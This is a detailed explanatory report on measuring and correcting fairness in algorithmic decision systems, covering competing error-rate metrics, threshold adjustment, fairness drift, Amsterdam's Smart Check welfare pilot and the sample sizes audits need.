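A fixed tolerance in percentage points is also easy to meet when an organisation selects very few people. Suppose it selects 5% of each group with a precision of 70%, and the base rates are 50% and 30%. The true positive rates are then 7% and 11.7%, which meets a five-point tolerance even though people who have the outcome are 1.67 times as likely to be selected in the second group as in the first. Bell and colleagues found that tight limits on numbers often made fairness easier to achieve, and attributed this to higher precision. Part of the effect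 may arise because low selection rates shrink the gap in percentage points. A monitor who expects low selection rates should also set a tolerance for the ratio.

### Are unequal error rates unfair?

Some researchers reject the idea that error rates should be equal across groups. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) argue in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that a fair decision-maker estimates each person's risk as accurately as possible and then applies the same threshold to everyone. Error rates will usually still differ between groups under this approach.

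Suppose each of two groups has 1,000 defendants, and every defendant has either a 60% or a 10% chance of reoffending. Group A has 500 people at each level, while group B has 200 at the higher level and 800 at the lower. A judge who knows these risks detains everyone above 50%, so people with the same risk are treated the same way in both groups. In group A, 200 of the 650 people who would not reoffend are detained, a false positive rate of 31%. In group B, 80 of the 800 who would not reoffend are detained, a rate of 10%.

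To equalise these rates, the judge would have to release about 338 people from group A who each have a 60% chance of reoffending, or detain about 185 people from group B who each have a 10% chance. Either way, the judge would treat people with the same risk differently because of their group.

Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. Whether a decision-maker applies the same standard to everyone depends on how they treat people at the margin, close to the threshold. A false positive rate averages over everyone, including people far from the threshold, so it partly measures how risk is spread within each group.

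Corbett-Davies and Goel show how misleading this can be with the Broward County data. They estimated each defendant's risk of arrest for a violent offence and assumed a threshold of 25%. To equalise false positive rates at the least cost, a court would need thresholds of 31% for Black defendants and 17% for white defendants. (Corbett-Davies and Goel print these the other way round, but that contradicts their own conclusion that white defendants would face the stricter standard.)

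They also made the estimates for Black defendants deliberately worse, by giving groups of low-risk and high-risk people the same average score. The false positive rate for Black defendants fell, but it matched the rate for white defendants only when the scores were barely better than guessing. This undercuts the argument by Hardt and colleagues that error-rate rules reward better predictions for a disadvantaged group, at least for a rule that covers false positives alone. The false positive rate for Black defendants would also fall if police started arresting many low-risk Black people for minor drug offences and judges released them before trial, but this would not be an improvement.

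The argument depends heavily on accurate risk estimates. Calibration doesn't guarantee accuracy, as Corbett-Davies and Goel themselves stress, because a bank with perfectly calibrated scores can still turn away reliable borrowers if it ignores their income and credit history. Ignoring group membership can also make estimates less accurate. In Broward County, fewer than half of women with a COMPAS score of 7 reoffended, compared with more than 60% of men with the same score, so a single score threshold would have been harsher on women.

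*Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019) proves that, for well-behaved data and a fixed threshold, more accurate models depart less from the single-threshold standard, within a margin of error. The result also holds for each group separately. A monitor who accepts the infra-marginality objection should therefore still check how well the model predicts for each group.

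The philosopher Brian Hedden takes the objection further in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021). Hedden imagines people in two rooms, each holding a coin marked with its true chance of landing heads. A predictor reads the marks and predicts heads for every coin with a chance above 50%. This seems unfair to no one. But if one room has 500 coins marked 60% and 500 marked 10%, and the other has 200 marked 60% and 800 marked 10%, the false positive rates are 31% and 10%, just as for the defendants. Other mixtures of coins make precision differ too. Hedden concludes that, of the common statistical criteria, only calibration within groups could be necessary for fairness.

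Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues reply in *People Are Not Coins* (2022) that a coin has its own known chance of landing heads, while most predictions about people rely on data about other, similar people. Fairness may require more in the second case. Also, nobody wronged the people in the room with more heads-biased coins, whereas real base rates often reflect past discrimination. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept this, but argue that it doesn't make current risk estimates inaccurate or show that altering them would help.

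Hedden's argument seems right that a gap in error rates is not unfair in itself. But in the coin example everyone can read the true chances, while someone monitoring a deployed system can't. A gap in false positive rates there might come from different base rates, bad scores or different thresholds, so it is a reason to investigate the cause.

### Choosing a metric

Since the metrics can't all be equal at once, someone has to decide which one matters most, and can sensibly start with the harm each kind of error does.

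| Decision | Error that does the most harm | Main metric |
|---|---|---|
| Detaining defendants before trial | Detaining someone who would not reoffend | False positive rate |
| Offering patients extra care | Missing someone who needs it | True positive rate |
| Recommending job applicants, with reliable records of performance | Rejecting someone who would do well | True positive rate |
| Recommending job applicants, with biased or missing records | Excluding a group whose ability the records understate | Selection rate |

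How a risk score is used matters as much as what it predicts. Chouldechova notes that some scores are meant to direct help towards people likely to reoffend, so a high score can be a benefit. The most harmful error is then failing to identify one of these people.

False positive rates and precision are easy to confuse, and they can lead to very different conclusions about fairness when the outcome is rare. Suppose a benefits office has 10,000 claimants in each of two groups, with 400 improper claims in group A and 100 in group B. It investigates 400 people from group A and 100 from group B, and half of the investigations in each group find an improper claim. Precision is 50% for both groups, but an honest claimant in group A has a 2.1% chance of being investigated, about four times the 0.5% chance in group B. Precision matters if the concern is wasted or unjustified investigations, and the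 false positive rate matters if the concern is the burden on honest people. Amsterdam faced this kind of choice with a model for screening welfare applications.

The threshold also involves a judgement about harm. Corbett-Davies and Goel show that, if errors are equally harmful for everyone, a court should detain a defendant when the estimated risk exceeds the harm of detention divided by the benefit of preventing a crime. If the benefit is twice the harm, the threshold is 50%. These values are political choices, which an organisation makes even if it never states them. They may also differ between groups, for example if detention does more damage in one community, which would weaken the case for a single threshold.

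The organisation should publish the other metrics alongside the main one, together with the base rates. Correcting the main metric can move harm elsewhere, and nobody will notice if the report contains only one figure. With the base rates, precision and true positive rates, anyone can repeat the COMPAS calculation above and see how much of a gap in false positives comes from each. These figures don't help if the recorded outcome is the wrong target, as it was for the health software that predicted costs.

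Evaluators should make these choices before seeing the results. Otherwise, a company in Northpointe's position could report precision of 63% and 59% and leave out false positive rates of 45% and 23%, and a critic could do the reverse. Bell and colleagues also recommend setting the tolerance in advance, in consultation with the people affected and experts in the field. The groups, the threshold and the minimum group size for reporting should be fixed in advance too, because changing any of them can turn a fail into a pass.

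### Correcting a model with separate thresholds

Once a monitor finds a gap, the quickest correction is to change each group's threshold without changing the model. Developers call this post-processing, and it works even when a software vendor won't share the model. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, September 2026) tested Fairlearn's ThresholdOptimizer, a widely used post-processing tool, in eight settings, including criminal justice, income prediction, consumer and farm loans, healthcare and education. Two of the settings use the same law school data, so there are seven independent datasets.

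Narla applied the tool to two or three common types of model in each setting, 21 cases in all, and measured the gap in selection rates between the most and least selected groups. When the tool was set to achieve demographic parity, the gap narrowed in nine of the 14 cases where it had started above 20 percentage points. It widened in three of the four cases where it had started below five points. Some of the results depend on how Narla measured them.

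| Setting and type of model | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|
| Law school, gradient boosting | 35.1 points | 3.0 points |
| COMPAS, logistic regression, all groups | 54.5 points | 71.4 points |
| COMPAS, logistic regression, groups of 30 or more | 38.5 points | 18.7 points |
| Student maths, random forest | 23.5 points | 36.3 points |
| Student maths, random forest, thresholds set on separate data | 23.5 points | 0.7 points |
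| Farm loans, gradient boosting | 0.9 points | 3.1 points |

The COMPAS test data included seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant, and the selection rate for a group of one can only be 0% or 100%. When Narla left out groups with fewer than 30 people, the tool narrowed the gap in 13 of the 14 cases. It failed in student maths because the thresholds were set on the same records used to train the model. With separate records, the gap almost disappeared. So the evidence that thresholds can reduce large gaps is stronger than it appears from the headline result, provided developers use separate data and groups of reasonable size.

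The gaps grew only slightly in models that were already close to parity. The largest increase was 2.2 points, and all three gaps stayed below the ten-point limit that Narla treats as acceptable. Two of the three cases come from the farm loans, where the groups are types of business. Four cases are too few to support a general rule.

The consumer loan results are more worrying. Before the correction, one model flagged borrowers in the poorest quarter as likely defaulters 2.8 times as often as those in the richest quarter. Afterwards the ratio was 0.97, close to parity. But the model had gone from flagging under 4% of borrowers to about 40% in every income group, when only 20% defaulted. Someone who looked only at the ratio would have called the correction a success. The fairness rule may not have caused this increase, because the tool also switched to a different measure of accuracy when it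 set the thresholds. Narla did not run the comparison that would separate the two effects. The same uncertainty applies to the study's accuracy losses, which ranged from almost nothing to 16 percentage points.

Narla also ran the tool with equalised odds as the goal, and found that success on one goal did not predict success on the other. For one healthcare model, the tool cut the gap in selection rates by 81% when the goal was equal selection rates, but cut the gap in error rates by only 12% when the goal was equalised odds. These were separate corrections, so they don't show how much improving one metric worsens the other.

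Using separate thresholds also means openly treating people differently by group. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that US courts presume such policies are suspect when government bodies adopt them, although a strong enough justification can make them lawful. An organisation should take legal advice before using this correction, even where it works well.

### Less discriminatory alternatives

A different model might have a smaller gap without separate thresholds and without doing its job any worse. US law has a name for this, a less discriminatory alternative, and Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints*, explain where it comes into an employment case based on disparate impact:

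1. The people suing show that a practice leads to systematically different results for a protected group, usually with statistics such as selection rates.
2. The employer shows that the practice serves a legitimate business need.
3. The people suing show that the employer could have met the same need with less disparity and without undue hardship. If they can't, they lose.

The last step is difficult when the practice is a large AI model. The obvious way to prove that a better model exists is to build one, but the people suing rarely have the money, expertise or data, and the developer can refuse to share its model on the grounds that it is a trade secret. The Justice Department's June 2026 opinion on Title VII would leave the burden of proving this with the people suing.

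Cen and colleagues suggest proving that a better model exists without building it. Every possible model has a gap in selection rates and a prediction error. The models that can't improve on one without getting worse on the other form the Pareto frontier. If the employer's model is on the frontier, narrowing the gap would reduce performance somewhat. If it is far from the frontier, other models have a smaller gap and perform just as well.

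Finding the frontier normally means training many large models. Cen and colleagues derive a formula for an upper bound on the frontier, which describes how the frontier shifts with model size and the amount of training data. The people suing could train as few as seven small models, fit the formula to them, and extrapolate to the size of the employer's model. They would need some test data, a small sample of the training data, and estimates of the size of the employer's model and its training set. A court might be more willing to order a company to hand these over than to hand over the model itself.

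The method has not yet been used in a real case. Cen and colleagues tested it on synthetic data, and it covers only demographic parity and one measure of prediction error. An employer's experts would also attack the extrapolation from small models to large ones. Even a convincing frontier doesn't show how much effort it would take to reach, which matters because the law requires only alternatives that avoid undue hardship.

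An organisation that owns its model doesn't need the formula, because it can train several versions with different inputs, targets and settings, discard those that perform too poorly, and compare the gaps among the rest. The best time to do this is before deployment and whenever it retrains the model. It should measure the gap again on fresh data for the version it chooses, because the smallest of many estimated gaps is probably small partly by luck. It also has to decide what "less discriminatory" means. A version with a smaller gap in selection rates may have a larger gap in false positives, and if the base rates differ, no version that makes informative but imperfect predictions will have the smallest possible gap on every metric.

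## Why can a model that passed its test become unfair in use?

A fairness test describes one model, one threshold and one set of people at one time. Four kinds of change can make the result out of date:

- Different people apply, or the outcome becomes more common in one group than before.
- The same features come to mean something different, because the world or the data behind them has changed.
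- The developer updates the model or moves the threshold.
- The system's own decisions affect people or the data that developers use to judge and retrain it.

Researchers call the result fairness drift, which *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* defines as performance that changes over time in ways that vary between groups. Drift can also narrow a gap between groups, as happened in Barcelona's shortlisting between 2017 and 2022.

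A fixed threshold can turn a small shift in scores into a large gap in selection rates. Suppose scores in groups A and B both follow a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, so any threshold selects the same share of each group. If group B's average then falls by three points, the same threshold selects a smaller share of group B than of group A.

| Threshold | Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio |
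|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 69.1% | 57.9% | 0.84 |
| 55 | 30.9% | 21.2% | 0.69 |
| 65 | 6.7% | 3.6% | 0.54 |

With the same shift, the model passes the four-fifths rule at the lowest threshold and fails it badly at the highest. The ratio alone isn't enough to identify the cause. A recruitment drive may have brought in less experienced applicants from group B, or a software change may have deleted part of group B applicants' work history. In the second case, the model now underrates those applicants.

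### When the applicants change

*Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (Asiaee and Aryan, 2026) works out what happens when only the base rates change. It assumes that, within each group, people with the outcome look the same to the model as before, and so do people without it. The true and false positive rates then stay the same, but selection rates and precision change. In the following example, a disease becomes more common in group B.

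| | Both groups at the test | Group A later | Group B later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 30% | 30% | 50% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Selection rate | 38% | 38% | 50% |
| Precision | 63% | 63% | 80% |

The model passed every check at the start and still satisfies equalised odds, but its impact ratio has fallen from 1.0 to 0.76. Asiaee and Aryan prove that a useful model with fixed thresholds can't keep demographic parity through such a change unless the shifts in the two groups exactly offset each other. Their method restores parity by resetting each group's threshold, but in this example that would break equalised odds.

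The assumption is plausible when, for example, one group's exposure to a disease rises. It fails when the mix of cases also changes. If a hospital starts screening group B more widely and finds milder cases, the model may miss a larger share of the group's cases, which would lower its true positive rate. In Corbett-Davies and Goel's example, police arrest many low-risk people, which lowers the false positive rate.

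*Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) reports falling precision in a score that the US Veterans Health Administration uses to predict hospitalisation or death within 90 days. The study used 27.8 million observations of 7.2 million veterans. Among the tenth of patients with the highest scores, precision fell from 18.3% for the 2016 scores to 14.3% for the 2020 scores, while the base rate, the share of all patients who had the outcome, fell from 3.8% to 3.0%. Combining the new base rate with the original true and false positive rates gives a precision of about 14.9%, so the lower base rate accounts for most of the fall. These figures cover all patients together, but by the same arithmetic, a fall in only one group's base rate would have opened a precision gap between groups.

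### When the same features mean something different

Property tax in Cook County, Illinois, shows how fairness can change while a system's outputs stay the same. The county assesses each home's value for tax and keeps that value for three years. Liu (2026), in *Fairness Drift*, measures how the ratio of assessed value to sale price varies with price. The slope would be zero in a fair system. In the county's southern suburbs it was −0.46 in 2017, which means that a home worth half as much as another had an assessment ratio, and therefore a tax rate, about 38% higher.

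Between 2017 and 2022, prices nearly doubled in the cheapest fifth of southern neighbourhoods but rose by only about a quarter in the most expensive fifth. The 2017 assessments of cheap homes became less excessive as prices caught up with them. This moved the slope to −0.38 and cut the penalty from about 38% to 30% before the county had changed any assessments.

The county had replaced its old regressions and undocumented manual adjustments with a machine-learning model and better data. In Chicago, where the county began using the model in 2021, it removed about half of the slope. In the southern suburbs, where the county began using it in 2023, it had no detectable effect. Part of the distortion there had already disappeared, and prices stopped rising that year in the neighbourhoods where they had been rising fastest, so the model set values in those neighbourhoods too high. In similar Chicago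 neighbourhoods, prices kept rising and the model set values too low. An evaluator who looked at only one of these places could easily have attributed the housing market's effects to the model.

The Chicago estimate is less certain than its size suggests. Under Liu's preferred statistical test, the p-value is 0.03 in one version of the analysis and 0.08 in another. The change in the southern slope before reassessment is simpler evidence, because nobody had revised the assessments yet, so they couldn't have caused it.

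Lenders face a similar problem when a recession makes employment history a stronger predictor of default. In *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025), racial gaps in selection rates ranged from about one to three percentage points across test years, and gaps in true positive rates from one to eight. Both gaps changed most in 2020–2021, but the recession in those years was simulated, so the results illustrate the mechanism but don't show how often it occurs.

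The data feeding a model can change even if the people it is used on don't. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four AI systems at one large healthcare organisation. Calibration drifted in all four, although none of the systems had changed since deployment. The drift was more strongly associated with changes in workflow, such as missing or late inputs, than with changes in the patients. If one group's test results start arriving late, perhaps because its local clinic has changed laboratories, a model can become less accurate for that group alone.

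### When an update changes the gap

Developers usually retrain a model when its performance declines, but they tend to judge the result by its overall performance. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, tested how such retraining affects gaps between groups. They used records of 1.74 million operations at US veterans' hospitals to build models that predict death, readmission or pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. They trained the models on 2013 data, then checked them every quarter from 2014 to 2023.

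Davis and colleagues left one version of each model unchanged and corrected the other whenever an automatic detector found that calibration had worsened across the whole patient population. They corrected the mortality model twice, the pneumonia model four times and the readmission model six times.

| Model and comparison | Frozen version | Corrected version |
|---|---|---|
| Readmission, race | Accuracy fell overall, gap stayed stable | Gap little changed |
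| Pneumonia, race | Accuracy gap widened | Both groups improved, gap remained |
| Readmission, sex | Accuracy gap widened | Gap returned to near its starting size |
| Mortality, sex | Accuracy gap widened | Gap widened less |
| Pneumonia, sex | Calibration gap narrowed because men's calibration worsened | Men's calibration improved more, so the gap stayed larger |

The last row shows a form of levelling down. A monitor who watched only the calibration gap would have preferred the frozen model, even though the corrected model served men better without serving women worse. Because men made up 91% of patients, a correction fitted to all patients was fitted mostly to men.

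*Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models* suggests that a model's performance may decline first for the groups it initially serves less well. The surgical data are mixed on this point. The models were less accurate for men from the start, and that gap widened. But the pneumonia model was initially 1.3 percentage points more accurate for Black patients than for White patients, and its accuracy then declined faster for Black patients.

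Accuracy is also a poor guide to who benefits. At the start, the pneumonia model was nine percentage points more accurate for women than for men, largely because it raised fewer false alarms about women. But its true positive rate was 18 percentage points lower for women, so among people who went on to develop pneumonia, it missed a larger share of the women than of the men.

The study is exploratory. Davis and colleagues tested many metrics without correcting for multiple comparisons, although they used a stricter significance cut-off of 0.01. They built the models for research, following the design of a widely used surgical risk calculator, so the results don't show how that calculator has drifted.

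### When decisions shape the data

A system can also create the evidence that seems to justify its decisions. Suppose a benefits office has 1,000 claimants in each of two groups, and 10% of claims in each group are improper. The office randomly selects 200 people from group A and 100 from group B to investigate, and finds 20 improper claims in group A and 10 in group B. If the system's developers treat everyone who wasn't investigated as honest, the recorded rate of improper claims is 2% in group A and 1% in group B.

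If the office divides next year's 300 investigations in proportion to these records, group A will again get 200, and the new data will again seem to confirm a difference between the groups, even though their true rates are the same. If it assigns all 300 to group A, which has the worse record, it will find about 30 improper claims there and none in group B.

Hiring and lending have a one-sided version of this problem, because rejected applicants leave no record of how they would have done. If a model scores a group too low, few of its members get the chance to show that their scores were wrong. Accepting or investigating a small random sample helps, because it produces outcomes for people regardless of how the model scored them.

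Decisions can also change people's circumstances. Someone who is refused a loan can't build a record of repaying it, which may lower their next score. *FairSense* (2025) simulates a lending system in which this feedback loop widens the gap between two groups until the lender no longer meets its demographic parity requirement. It measures the harm as either the average or the maximum increase over the starting gap. If the gap over four periods is 2, 4, 9 and 5 percentage points, the average increase is three points and the maximum is seven. Someone monitoring for a brief but severe disparity would use the maximum.

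In medicine, a feedback loop can make a good model look worse than it is. If a doctor responds to a warning and prevents the complication, the warning looks like a false alarm in the records. Precision will then appear to fall most for whichever group gets the best care.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried harder than most organisations to build a fair system, and it gave journalists unusual access to the results. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to decide which welfare applications to send to investigators. Caseworkers had been making that decision by hand, and more than half of the investigations found no wrongdoing. Investigators could demand bank records, summon applicants to meetings and visit their homes. The city hoped to investigate fewer people while finding more applications with errors.

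According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), Amsterdam trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. The city chose an explainable boosting machine, which lets staff see how each feature affects a score. The 15 features included an applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of addresses. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. An application with a score above 0.56 went to an investigator.

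Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes two weaknesses in the training data. Caseworkers had chosen whom to investigate partly by subjective judgement, so the model could learn their biases. More than half of the training cases were also labelled as worth investigating, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of the beneficiary population.

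The city defined fairness as an equal "false positive share": the model should wrongly flag the same percentage of all applicants in each group. If it wrongly flagged 15 of every 100 women who applied, it should also wrongly flag 15 of every 100 men. The city wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. The metric was also practical, because the city only had to learn the true outcomes for people the model flagged.

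In May 2022 the city tried the model on applications from the previous year. Investigators rechecked the flagged cases, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch nationality than Dutch nationals, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city ran the same test on its caseworkers and found that they were instead more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

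The city then reweighted the training data. Suppose 40 of 100 Western cases and 60 of 100 non-Western cases merited investigation. A standard method would count each of those 40 Western cases as 1.25 cases and each of those 60 non-Western cases as 0.83. Among cases that did not merit investigation, it would count each Western case as 0.83 and each non-Western case as 1.25. In the reweighted data, half of each group's cases would merit investigation, so inferring nationality from other features would not improve the model's predictions.

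The reweighted model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants, and internal tests suggested it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. However, Lighthouse Reports found that the model's false positive rate was already higher for full-time parents than for other applicants, and that reweighting widened this gap. The city had not checked whether applicants had children.

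In 2023 the city used the model on nearly 1,600 live applications. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were more likely to be wrongly flagged than other applicants. The model also led to more investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. In November 2023 the official in charge, Rutger Groot Wassink, ended the pilot. The project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

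The city went back to caseworkers, whose decisions its own analysis had found to be biased. Its public *Researchworthiness* entry in the Algorithm Register, last changed in September 2025, lists Smart Check as out of use. The entry still includes the conclusion from before the pilot that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

### How the verdict depended on the metric

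Lighthouse Reports published four measures of the first model's performance for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. The last two rows of this table follow from them.

| | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate (flagged) | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| False discovery rate | 33.33% | 39.60% |
| False positive share (the city's metric) | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| False positive rate | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| Base rate | about 60% | about 47% |
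| True positive rate | about 59% | about 44% |

Among applicants who had done nothing to merit investigation, those who were not Dutch were much more likely to be flagged. But a larger share of the flags on Dutch applicants were wrong, so someone defending the model could have quoted that share, the false discovery rate, and claimed that the model was biased in favour of non-Dutch applicants.

That defence depends on the base rates being much higher than caseworkers saw in ordinary applications. Suppose the model kept the same true and false positive rates, but only 7% of applicants in each group merited investigation. The false discovery rate would be about 91% for non-Dutch applicants and 89% for Dutch applicants, which would reverse which group has the higher rate. Ordinary applicants would also differ from these cases in other ways, so this is an illustration, not a forecast of the pilot.

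After reweighting, the gap in the city's metric shrank but the gap in false discovery rates grew. Lighthouse Reports calls this trade-off "mathematically guaranteed" when base rates differ, and that is too strong. Its explanation refers to the false positive rate, which is not the metric the city chose. The city's metric has a simple relationship with two of the others:

false positive share = false discovery rate × selection rate

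If a model has equal selection rates and equal false discovery rates across groups, it must also have equal false positive shares, whatever the base rates. For example, if 60% of non-Dutch applicants and 47% of Dutch applicants merited investigation, the city could flag 40% of each group and be wrong about 35% of those it flagged. The false positive share would then be 14% in both groups. The false positive rate would differ because it is calculated only among applicants who did not merit investigation, who make up 40% of the non-Dutch group and 53% of the Dutch group. It would be 35% for non-Dutch applicants and 26% for Dutch applicants.

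Under the impossibility theorems, it is still possible to narrow one gap without widening another. A more accurate model could have narrowed several at once, but reweighting did not produce one.

The 35% and 26% in the earlier example show a weakness in the city's choice. The false positive share is calculated over everyone in a group, including people who did submit faulty applications. When the shares are equal, blameless applicants in the group with the higher base rate still face a greater risk of wrongful investigation. A city that mainly wants to protect blameless applicants should compare false positive rates, though it would then also need to check a sample of the people the model didn't flag.

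### How strong is the pilot evidence?

The 22% figure for women could partly be due to chance. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of men and 12.2% of women, z would be 1.4, which is not significant. The 95% confidence interval would run from women being 8% less likely than men to be wrongly flagged to 61% more likely. If the rates were 20% and 24.4%, z would be 2.1, just above the usual cut-off for significance. The analysis also covered eight characteristics, and eight independent tests would have about a one-in-three chance of producing at least one false alarm. These tests overlapped, though, because three of them used different age limits.

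Chance alone doesn't make the city's decision unreasonable. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say the model wasn't discriminating. The city had set out to show the model was fair before relying on it, and the pilot hadn't shown that. The model also hadn't reduced investigations, although doing so was one of the main reasons for building it.

The cause of the reversal is harder to establish. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the threshold was too low for live applications because the model had learned from data with far more cases worth investigating. A higher threshold would have flagged fewer people, but it wouldn't necessarily have closed the gaps. The applicants may have changed between 2022 and 2023. The checks certainly did, from an exercise to real investigations in the pilot. Some of reweighting's apparent success may also have been luck that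 did not carry over to new applicants.

The records also have problems. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual data, so Lighthouse Reports sent its tests to officials, who ran them and returned totals. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes this as the first such arrangement the organization knows of. The officials could not reproduce the original split between training and test data. Some results for the reweighted model differed from the city's bias report by more than rounding would explain, but the conclusions were the same.

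The accounts also differ about the pilot. Lighthouse Reports dates it to June–August 2023 and the Algorithm Register to April–July. Pulitzer Center says a human reviewed the same applications as the model, while Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the old process, so the city could no longer compare the two for bias. A parallel review could have shown whether caseworkers also wrongly flagged more women among the same applicants. If they had, the city would have had less reason to think that going back to caseworkers was fairer.

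### Auditing a model that will change

An audit takes months, and the owner may want to replace the model before it ends. An earlier approach requires the new model to make the same decisions as the old one on a set of test cases. But those cases reveal so much about the old model that any replacement agreeing with it on all of them must be nearly identical to it, so the owner can't make a meaningful update.

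Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, propose a looser rule. The new model may decide individual cases differently as long as its gap in selection rates stays the same within a tolerance. The process has three steps:

1. The owner gives the auditor a sample of the old model's decisions and describes the class of models it might switch to.
2. The auditor estimates the old model's gap from the sample.
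3. The auditor looks for models in the new class with the same gap. A weak audit finds one of them. A strong audit identifies all of them, which Ajarra and Basu call the prospect class.

For a weak audit of a limited number of candidate models, they give a bound on the sample size of the order of

(18/*ε*²) × ln(8*M*/*δ*)

where *M* is the number of candidates, *ε* is the tolerance and *δ* is the permitted chance of failure. Taken at face value, with 1,000 candidates, a tolerance of five percentage points and a 5% chance of failure, this comes to about 86,000 records. A million candidates would raise it only to about 136,000, but halving the tolerance would multiply it by four. If the class is infinite, the requirement depends on how many different patterns of selection across the two groups its models can produce. If the models are flexible enough to fit any pattern in any amount of data,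 no sample is large enough.

Ajarra and Basu tested the method on COMPAS and student performance data, replacing a simple regression with a neural network or a random forest. In their summary of results, the error in the estimated gap with 1,000 records is 2.3 percentage points for COMPAS and 0.8 points for the student data. This doesn't fit well with their statement that errors stayed below half a point.

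The larger limitation is that the rule can preserve an existing disparity. If the old model had a large gap in selection rates, a replacement with the same gap would qualify. As with any check of selection rates alone, a replacement could also pass but make far worse choices within one group. The guarantee covers a change of model only if the applicants stay the same.

Laws on audit timing can similarly leave disparities undetected when the market changes but the model doesn't. New York City requires annual audits, Liu notes, while the EU requires a new conformity assessment only when a provider substantially modifies a high-risk system. Colorado's 2024 law required an assessment every year and within 90 days of a substantial modification, but its replacement, which takes effect in January 2027, drops the requirement. The EU's rules on lifetime monitoring don't specify what should trigger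 a review. Liu recommends testing again when the market moves unevenly, whether or not the model has changed.

For a hiring or welfare system, the equivalent triggers would be a change in the mix of applicants, in one group's average score or in the share of missing inputs. An organisation can track these long before it knows who was qualified or whose claim was improper. In the four clinical systems Kopanitsa studied, missing and late inputs gave early warning, while checks that relied on patients' outcomes lagged. The alarm should prompt a full comparison of error rates, since the relationship between inputs and outcomes can change even when the inputs are stable.

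## How much data does detection take, and how should a live system be tested repeatedly?

Suppose a system selects 50% of group A and 40% of group B. An auditor who tests for a difference at the usual 5% significance level needs about 385 people from each group for an 80% chance of finding it. If the rates are 5% and 4%, the auditor needs about 6,740 from each group, even though the impact ratio is 0.8 in both cases.

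Both figures come from the same formula. With selection rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of people needed in each group is about

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 is the z-test's cut-off and 0.84 is the extra margin that gives an 80% chance of clearing it. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap, halving the gap roughly quadruples the data needed to detect it. For rates of 50% and 40%, the term in square brackets is 0.49 and the squared gap is 0.01. For 5% and 4%, the bracketed term falls to 0.086, but the squared gap falls much further, to 0.0001, so more data is needed.

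The size of the smaller group usually limits what an audit can detect. If group A is ten times the size of group B, the auditor needs about 208 people from group B and 2,080 from group A to tell a rate of 50% from one of 40%. Even unlimited data on group A would only reduce the number needed from group B to 188.

A version of the formula also gives the smallest gap that a test had an 80% chance of detecting:

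smallest detectable gap ≈ 2.8 × √[2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*]

With 100 people per group and selection rates around 45%, the smallest gap a test can reliably detect is about 20 percentage points. An auditor who finds no significant difference should report that figure next to the result, because the test could easily have missed a smaller gap. In the earlier example based on Amsterdam's welfare pilot, where the model wrongly flagged 10% of men and 12.2% of women, a z-test would find the difference less than a third of the time. The rate for women would have to be about 14.6% for the test to have an 80% chance of finding a difference.

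### Why error rates need more data

A true positive rate covers only people who have the outcome. If 10% of patients develop a complication, an auditor who needs 385 patients with the complication in each group must collect records on 3,850 patients per group, then wait to learn which of them developed it.

The extra data can be worth collecting. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) examined a model that predicts whether people earn more than $50,000. The model's developers had trained it to select men and women equally often. The gap in selection rates was only 0.4 percentage points, but the gap in true positive rates was 32 points.

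Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, tested how often an audit of error rates misses something without any sign that it has. They simulated 12,000 patients for each of 16 diseases, trained models to predict the diseases, and audited the models by 15 characteristics. For each characteristic, they measured the largest gap between any two groups in true or false positive rates.

| Characteristic | Average gap | People with the disease in the smallest group | Smallest detectable gap | Diseases with a significant gap |
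|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance | 51 points | 39 | 29 points | 16 of 16 |
| Race | 27 points | 9 | 60 points | 11 of 16 |
| Food security | 19 points | 123 | 16 points | 16 of 16 |
| Age | 11 points | 30 | 33 points | 0 of 16 |
| Sex | 3 points | 149 | 15 points | 0 of 16 |

The results for age and sex look the same if the auditor reports only significance. Roy and colleagues had not built in any disparity by sex, so finding none was reassuring. For age, the average gap was 11 points, but the smallest age group had too few patients with the disease to show whether a gap of that size was real.

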